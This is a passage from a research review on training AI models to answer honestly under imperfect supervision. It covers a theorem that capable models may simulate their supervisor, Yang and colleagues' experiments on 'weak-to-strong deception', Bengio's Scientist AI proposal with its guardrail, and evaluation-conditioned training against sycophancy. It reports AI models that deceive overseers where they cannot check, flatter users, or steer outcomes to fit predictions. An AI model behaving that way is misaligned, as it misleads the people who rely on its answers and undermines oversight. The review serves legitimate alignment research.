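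The first result concerns supervisors who make learnable mistakes. A mistake is learnable if the model's best guess about the supervisor's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Suppose a model is 90% sure that a program has a bug. If the supervisor gets 20% of all programs wrong at random, the chance of the verdict "bug" is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, so the honest answer earns the most reward. If the supervisor instead misses 70% of bugs like this one and never raises a false alarm, the chance is 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%, so the model earns more by answering "no bug".

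Therefore, when a supervisor makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable model is dishonest and simulates the supervisor. The proof assumes, among other technical conditions, that the model's answer affects only its reward. It also covers only models that collect all the available reward. A conservative objective is meant to prevent a student from doing this, so the result may not apply to a student trained with one.

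The second result, the impossibility theorem, assumes a supervisor who makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions. If a training strategy is indifferent between all the models that are robustly capable in training, it may produce a simulator instead of an honest model. The proof compares two goals:

1. Let the first goal be to give the most probable true answer, and the second to match the supervisor's verdict.
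2. The supervisor makes no mistakes in training, so the same answers are best for both goals there.
3. Take a model that pursues the second goal under all conditions. In training, it also does as well as possible on the first, so it is robustly capable.
4. An indifferent strategy may therefore produce this model. Under conditions in which the supervisor is wrong, the model gives the supervisor's answer and not its own.

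The proof still holds after adding a consistency term if the supervisor's beliefs are coherent, because the honest model and the simulator both get the highest possible reward.

The conclusion depends largely on the assumption of indifference. If training could produce any model with a perfect score, and a simulator has one, then training could produce a simulator. The paper's abstract is broader than the theorem, since it rules out guaranteed success for any feedback-based strategy that "depends only on agent behaviour". Such a strategy might still favour some perfect-scoring models over others. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, reaches some solutions more easily than others, and a penalty for moving away from the prior adds another preference.

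But indifference, as Friedl and colleagues define it, depends on what the developers know. A bias in the training process avoids the theorem's conclusion only if someone can show that it favours honesty, and the distances in the table above don't settle whether it does. The theorem also rules out only a guarantee that training will produce an honest model. It gives no probability that training will produce a simulator, and a strategy that usually produced honest models would be compatible with it.

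The abstract's description doesn't cover methods that use a model's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues suggest using to provide feedback. These methods would still have to distinguish the model's own belief from its representation of the supervisor's belief. Farquhar and colleagues found that contrast-consistent search often fails to do this.

In other respects the theorem's setting is favourable, because it assumes that the model and the developers divide the world into the same variables, so every question has a clear meaning for the model. Christiano and colleagues are most worried about cases where this assumption is false and an honest answer requires a difficult translation. The results also apply to systems designed to answer questions without pursuing goals, such as the proposed Scientist AI.

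Friedl and colleagues point out that getting honest answers from a model differs from the problems mechanism design solves. An auction can get bidders to reveal what an item is worth to them because the winner pays and receives the item. A deployed model usually gets no reward for an honest answer, so its honesty has to come from how it generalised in training.

### Good behaviour only where the supervisor is knowledgeable

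Neither the vault nor the theorem shows how trained models behave. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) looked for what they call weak-to-strong deception, in which a student behaves well on questions its supervisor understands and badly on questions the supervisor doesn't.

In their first experiments, the student had to pick the less harmful of two replies to a prompt. They used 4,000 true labels to train the supervisor, 4,000 labels from the supervisor to train the student, and another 4,000 examples for testing. They counted a model as "knowing" the answer to a test question if a copy of it trained on true labels gave the correct reply a probability of at least 75%.

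They then gave students a second goal that conflicted with harmlessness, and compared them with a student that had only the first. In the explicit version, whenever the student leaned towards the harmful reply, an extra term in the loss pushed it further that way. In the more realistic implicit version, the student also trained on 4,000 comparisons of how helpful replies were. Some loss of harmlessness was to be expected, and the experiment tested where it fell:

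deception score = new mistakes on questions the student knows and the supervisor doesn't ÷ all new mistakes

The student with two goals makes a new mistake when it gets a question wrong that the student with one goal got right. If the second goal causes 100 new mistakes and 30 of them are on questions that only the student knows, the score is 0.3.

All the scores were about 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially when the smallest GPT-2 model was the supervisor. Scores were higher with stronger students and lower with stronger supervisors, with the other model held fixed. Doubling the strength of the explicit conflict also raised the scores. The pattern held when students were given only the supervisor's preferred reply and not its confidence, and for students as large as Llama 3 70B. Yang and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

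Yang and colleagues go too far in treating any score above zero as a sign of deception. If only the student can answer 30% of the test questions, new mistakes scattered at random would give a score of about 0.3. A stronger student can answer more questions that its supervisor can't, so its score would rise even if its mistakes had nothing to do with the supervisor. Yang and colleagues checked for this with GPT-2 XL as the supervisor. The score rose faster than the share of questions only the student could answer, particularly in the explicit version, so the growing share doesn't explain the whole trend.

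Another explanation is that weak labels leave the student unsure of exactly these questions. In one example, a user asks how to steal electricity, and the models have to choose between instructions and a reply that suggests legal alternatives:

| Model | Probability given to the harmless reply |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (supervisor) | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B trained on true labels | 0.99 |
| Mistral 7B trained on GPT-2's labels | 0.53 |
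| The same, with helpfulness as a second goal | 0.30 |

Weak supervision had already left Mistral almost evenly split between the two answers, so a modest push towards helpfulness was enough to change its choice. For this reason alone, answers to questions the supervisor doesn't understand would tend to change first, even if the student doesn't represent what its supervisor knows. Comparing these questions with ones that the supervisor did understand, but on which the single-goal student was equally unsure, would help to separate the two explanations.

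The scores also don't measure honesty in the sense used here. They use a differently trained copy to determine what the student "knows", but weak labels may have changed which reply the student itself considers harmless, so its mistakes could be honest. The models date from 2019 to 2024, so this is early evidence. A test on newer models would need to measure the trained student's beliefs directly.

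Yang and colleagues also compared training on weak labels with training on true ones for students with no second goal, and found the same pattern, though with lower scores. They acknowledge that this may only mean that the students had copied wrong labels, since more of a stronger student's knowledge is in areas where its supervisor is often wrong. The pattern also appeared in a small test with GPT-2 models, in which they replaced harmlessness with admitting that a question has no answer and kept helpfulness as the conflicting goal.

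Filtering the labels did little to prevent it. Yang and colleagues kept only correct labels to which the supervisor gave at least 75% probability, but the scores did not reliably improve. They suggest that students may infer what a supervisor doesn't know from which examples are missing. A simpler possibility is that students remained unsure about the harder questions because they were trained without any labels on them. Giving less weight to uncertain labels also had limited benefit.

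Putting an intermediate model between the supervisor and the student worked better. With Mistral 7B as the final student, it improved accuracy and consistently lowered deception scores, though they remained well above zero. Yang and colleagues think this is because the intermediate model can answer some questions that the first supervisor can't, which leaves fewer that only the student can answer.

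## Changing what the model is trained to predict

A model trained to match its supervisor's verdicts can succeed by being honest or by imitating the supervisor, because training treats each verdict as true. In two proposals from 2026, developers instead record the source of each piece of text or feedback. The model learns to treat each statement or rating as a product of its source, and developers then ask it questions that aren't tied to any source it was trained on.

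The more ambitious proposal is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a Montreal non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of the system as a predictor that takes a statement, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030", and returns the probability that it is true. The predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior rather than to predict the next piece of text. The posterior is the set of probabilities that Bayes' rule gives when a broad prior over explanations of the world, weighted towards short ones, is updated on all the training data.

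### What people say and what is true

The raw text is the same as for ordinary models, but a step called contextualisation labels each record as either a factual statement or a communication act. A factual statement records a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proven theorem. Nearly everything else is labelled a communication act, which records only that a particular source said something at a particular time.

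Suppose the training data record that an engineer said a bridge is safe. The statement "the bridge is safe" is a latent variable, which means the data don't show directly whether it is true and the predictor has to infer a probability for it. The predictor is trained so that whenever it explains why somebody made a claim, it also accounts for whether the claim is true.

With invented numbers, suppose that 90% of such bridges are safe. The engineer, whom the builder pays, calls 95% of safe bridges safe, but also 80% of unsafe ones. A strain gauge, which the engineer hasn't seen, gives a reading that is 20 times as common on unsafe bridges as on safe ones. Bayes' rule then gives:

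| Evidence in the data | Probability that the engineer says the bridge is safe | Probability that the bridge is safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| The engineer's statement | 1 | 0.91 |
| The gauge reading | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Both | 1 | 0.35 |

The gauge reading hardly changes what the engineer will probably say, but it greatly lowers the probability that the bridge is safe. A model that had learned to give the engineer's answers couldn't express that difference. Under an exact posterior, ten newspapers quoting the engineer would also add almost nothing to the evidence from the original report.

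### Where the factual questions get their meaning

The data contain few verified facts relevant to the questions people most want to ask, such as what someone intends or whether a policy will work. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Bengio said that the predictor needs verified facts mainly because it learns a form of question from them. Computer-checked proofs and program outputs show it how factual statements behave. It must then apply the same form to psychology or politics, where almost all the data it has seen are communication acts. Bengio doubts that a small percentage of errors among the verified facts would matter much.

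Bengio and colleagues give two reasons to expect this to work. First, a single fact can explain many records. For example, the bridge being unsafe would explain the gauge reading, a contractor's complaint and a sudden closure. Second, a model can interpret new sentences because they combine familiar words in familiar ways. Both reasons are assumptions, which Bengio and colleagues support with informal arguments and say developers should test.

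However, "engineers generally believe the bridge is safe" also explains many records. Where the whole profession shares a misconception, it explains what engineers write better than the truth does. If the predictor came to use "the bridge is safe" to mean that engineers believe it is safe, it would be a human simulator that states human beliefs in the form reserved for facts. Measurements would be evidence against that meaning, but only on subjects that somebody has measured. When asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio (2025) named this kind of drift in what the latent variables mean, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. He has arguments that it shouldn't happen but can't completely rule it out.

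The proposed tests compare the predictor's answers across paraphrases, translations and contradictions, and between the two forms of statement. They would detect an incoherent meaning, but most of them would miss a coherent human misconception, as other consistency checks do.

### Training that ignores consequences

A predictor can also become accurate by changing the world to fit its predictions. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer on the Brazil team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then loses on purpose. To remove this incentive, developers would train the predictor on a fixed dataset and never use the effects of its answers to reward it or to choose between versions of it. LawZero calls this requirement consequence invariance.

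Scientist AI rules out reinforcement learning on future accuracy, which Bengio says earlier researchers had in mind when they considered AI systems that only answer questions. A system trained this way could improve its later accuracy by lying now if the lie brought it more computing power or made the world easier to predict. Scientist AI could still forecast the effects of its own answers. Developers could record those effects later and use them in a new training run, but only as ordinary data to explain.

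Sometimes more than one prediction would come true if it were published. Suppose that announcing a 5% chance of a bank failing leaves the risk at 5%, while announcing 90% starts a run that raises it to 90%. Training is meant to produce a predictor that favours neither answer. A separate program, with rules that people can inspect, chooses which one to publish, for example by picking the less harmful one.

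The formal version requires training to treat possible futures alike if the prior doesn't distinguish between them. In one of the paper's examples, predictions nudge a position left or right along a line. A predictor with this symmetry can't steer the position to +5 from every starting point, because it would then have to steer it to −5 from the mirror-image starting points. It could still steer the position to 0, which is its own mirror image, so the symmetry blocks only some kinds of steering. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that the symmetry is difficult to check from a system's behaviour.

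### Withholding instead of lying

Developers can convert the predictor's probabilities into "true" when they are near 1, "false" when they are near 0, and "unknown" in between. Bengio claims that such a predictor may fail to report something it has learned, but that people can trust its confident answers. He calls this "not a complete solution" to eliciting latent knowledge, but thinks it is enough for safety because people can refuse any action that the predictor doesn't confidently rate as safe.

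The paper defines a failure of caution for any small number ρ. The predictor fails on a question if it gives a probability above 1 − ρ/2 when the exact posterior is below 1 − ρ, or makes the corresponding mistake near 0. With ρ = 0.1, an answer of 0.96 is a failure if the posterior is 0.85. Bengio and colleagues prove that the share of questions on which the predictor fails this way shrinks to zero as training continues.

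The proof is short because it assumes most of the result, namely that the predictor's answers converge to the posterior on the questions people will ask. Once an answer is close enough to the posterior, the two can't differ by ρ/2. The predictor may still give overconfident answers to rare questions. The guarantee is also relative to the posterior, not the truth, so if all the data suggest that an unsafe bridge is safe, the predictor can be confidently wrong.

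Most questions about harm concern uncertain events, which nobody can establish as true or false in advance. Bengio proposes asking about the probability itself. "The posterior probability that this bridge collapses within a year is below 1%" is a mathematical statement about the prior and the data, so it is already either true or false. The bridge stays closed unless the predictor is confident that the statement is true.

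This is a conservative objective, meaning that it treats an uncertain answer as better than a confident error. A predictor that answered 0.5 to everything would never be confidently wrong, so caution is useful only alongside accuracy. Refusing to answer must also be safe, which it may not be if the closed bridge is the only road to a hospital. The paper leaves such cases to a separate analysis.

### The safety argument

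Before releasing an answer, the system uses the predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the log-odds of a harm the designers have specified, compared with giving no answer. If the estimated increase reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it would, even with this guardrail, raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a limit the designers set.

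The main theorem bounds the chance that training has produced a dangerous predictor at any given step:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The untrained predictors that random initialisation could produce can be grouped by their loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

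Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a mental-health chatbot seriously harms 100 users, each through 100 replies that a guardrail wrongly approves. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

The paper gives this estimate only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the estimate is so small because it treats the mistakes as independent. If 1% of predictors had learned that flattering vulnerable people is harmless, that single misconception could produce all 10,000 mistakes, and the share would be 1%. Weak supervisors make systematic errors of this sort, and a predictor trained on human writing could learn them. According to the paper's appendix, the estimate can fail if the loss barely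 penalises the harmful mistakes.

The argument that C is small rests on consequence invariance. Training gets no signal that a predictor is dangerous, so it could favour dangerous ones only by accident. This is a good reason to doubt that training would search for harmful predictors, but it doesn't provide an estimate of C. Accidents could be common if the features that make a predictor accurate also give its mistakes a common cause. Researchers can't compute C or R directly. They could disprove the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them wouldn't prove it.

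The argument also separately assumes that the exact posterior is safe when used with the guardrail. It excludes deliberate misuse and harm from honest mistakes.

### Experiments, cost and the impossibility theorem

The paper reports no experiments. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio described two experiments that LawZero planned. One would train models of under about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. The other would fine-tune a larger existing model and track whether deception falls as training continues. Fine-tuning is far cheaper, but the mathematical guarantees apply only to training from scratch. LawZero had already found that most of the open models it tried lost benchmark performance after a little fine-tuning on any data. Bengio suspects that their developers had overfitted them to the benchmarks.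 These losses make it hard to measure whether the new objective reduces capability.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that a monitor as capable as the system it watches would roughly double the computing bill. Bengio accepted this, but thinks a specialised guardrail could be cheaper. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy, but a full-scale model would need billions. Bengio expects Scientist AI to be more capable than ordinary models of the same size because it would reason about causes. Wiblin replied that, if so, companies would already be investing in it. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics and that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to what they have.

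Wiblin also asked whether lessons from mathematics would carry over to psychology. Bengio said that a failure would show up as low confidence. That is a fair answer for a predictor that has learned too little, but one whose factual statements have taken on the wrong meaning could be confident and wrong.

One theoretical objection is that the impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues also applies to Scientist AI. A model can answer as its evaluator would without having goals, so a lack of goals isn't enough by itself. Friedl and colleagues cite the 2025 version of the proposal and don't analyse the training objective in the 2026 paper. Francis Rhys Ward worked on both their paper and the 2026 one.

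They differ over what training can single out. The theorem covers strategies that could produce any model with a perfect score, including a simulator. Bengio and colleagues require an objective that only the exact posterior minimises, so a predictor that gave the engineer's opinion as the probability that the bridge is safe would score worse. The theorem's premise would be false for such an objective. But the data never show whether the bridge is safe, so the prior and the assumption about meaning have to separate the honest predictor from the simulator. Nobody has yet shown that they do so in a trainable network.

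The papers also use "honest" differently. Bengio and colleagues use it to describe a predictor that approximates the posterior without regard to the effects of its answers, rather than one that reports its own beliefs. A network could do this and still have knowledge in its internal states that no statement elicits. Bengio and colleagues accept this possibility, describe the problem of eliciting latent knowledge as only partially mitigated, and argue that their safety case doesn't need a full solution.

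### Telling the model who is judging

Harris and colleagues' evaluation-conditioned training applies a similar idea to feedback. Each training prompt includes a description of the evaluator whose standards the feedback reflects. After training, developers describe a better evaluator than any in the training prompts. They hope that a model that has learned to agree with gullible evaluators and to be accurate for strict ones will be accurate for a perfectly strict one.

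Evaluation-conditioned training tries to get more out of poor feedback by letting the model learn from the differences between evaluators. It is related to inoculation prompting, in which training prompts explicitly justify a bad behaviour so that the model doesn't adopt it elsewhere.

One experiment used slanted political writing. Harris and colleagues generated 3,240 pairs of prompts and a response to each prompt in one of four editorial styles, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the responses with correct style labels, with shuffled labels, or with none. They then asked for responses under a new label, "unbiased", and tested whether the model treated opposite sides of an issue alike on 1,350 unseen pairs:

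| Model | Even-handed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without labels | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Fine-tuned with shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| Fine-tuned with correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |
| Original model, told to be unbiased | 82.0% | 8.7% |

Correct labels helped, and the comparison with shuffled labels shows that extra text in the prompt wasn't the reason. But the original model was still the most even-handed. Fine-tuning on slanted writing lowered the even-handedness score by about 32 points, and correct labels recovered 15 of them. Developers would do better not to fine-tune the model this way unless they badly wanted fewer refusals. Claude Haiku 4.5 assigned the scores, and it is closely related to the model that wrote the training responses, so Harris and colleagues treat the results as directional.

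The other experiment started from a model that already had the fault. Qwen2.5 7B saw a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was correct. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it according to how suggestible the evaluator was. When the user's answer was wrong, the basic rewards were:

| Evaluator's suggestibility | Reward for rejecting the answer | Reward for accepting it |
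|---|---|---|
| 0% (only after training) | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 150% | 1 | 1.5 |

Training used suggestibility levels from 50% to 150%, and the test used a label of 0%. With correct labels, the model accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% without labels and 47.6% with shuffled labels. Average accuracy was 73.8% with correct labels, 51.5% without labels and 48.4% with shuffled labels. In six of the nine runs with correct labels, the model learned to follow the label well, but in the other three it stayed sycophantic.

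### Extrapolating to an ideal evaluator

Both experiments require less extrapolation than the method would need in practice. "Unbiased" lies in the middle of the four political styles, so the model only had to interpolate between positions it had seen. In the arithmetic task, every evaluator below 100% suggestibility already gave a higher reward for rejecting a wrong answer than for accepting it, so the model could do well at 0% by continuing what it had learned to do at 50%. If suggestibility was spread evenly over the range, the model trained without labels earned an average reward of 1 for accepting a wrong answer, the same as for rejecting it, so the reward gave it no incentive to change.

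Developers also can't describe a flaw in their evaluators unless they know about it. They can label a rater as suggestible if they have noticed that the rater gives in to users. A misconception that every evaluator shares, including the people who write the labels, would affect the feedback under every description.

Even with accurate labels, "an ideal evaluator" is ambiguous. The model might learn to predict what someone who knows everything it knows would approve, which is the honest answer. It might instead simulate the most careful human inspector, as a model could in the vault example. Labels from hurried and careful inspectors are equally consistent with both interpretations, because no inspector in the training data caught a fault beyond human understanding.

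Researchers could make the arithmetic test harder by training only with evaluators above 100% suggestibility, so that agreeing with a wrong answer always received the highest reward, and then testing the model at 0%. The model would have to infer accurate behaviour from a trend in the rewards, without ever having received a higher reward for it.
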